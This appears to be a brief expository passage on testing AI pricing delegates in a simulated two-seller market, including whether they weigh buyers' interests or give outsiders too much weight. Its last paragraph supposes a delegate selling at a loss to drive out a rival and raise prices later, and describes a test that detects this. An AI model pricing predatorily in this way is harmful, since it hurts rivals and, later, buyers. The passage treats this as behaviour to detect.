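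A delegate can also be too lenient because nobody told it about some of the outsiders. When it explains its choices, it may then discuss fairness at length, but only between the participants. To check, the tester can add a sentence about buyers to the description of the two-seller market. If the agents had been producing 6 in total and move to 8, the original instructions were incomplete. If they stay at 6, they know about the buyers but are not taking their interests into account.

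Prices that stay below cost are a sign that the rule gives outsiders too much weight. A programmer can cause this by making each of two delegates count all of consumer surplus instead of half. A price below the competitive level but still above cost is less alarming. The moral agents' price of 1.436 was well above their cost of 1, and their customers gained more than the sellers lost.

A delegate may also sell at a loss to drive out a rival and raise prices later, so low prices alone don't show that it gives weight to buyers' interests. The tester should remove the rival from the simulation and see whether the price stays low.
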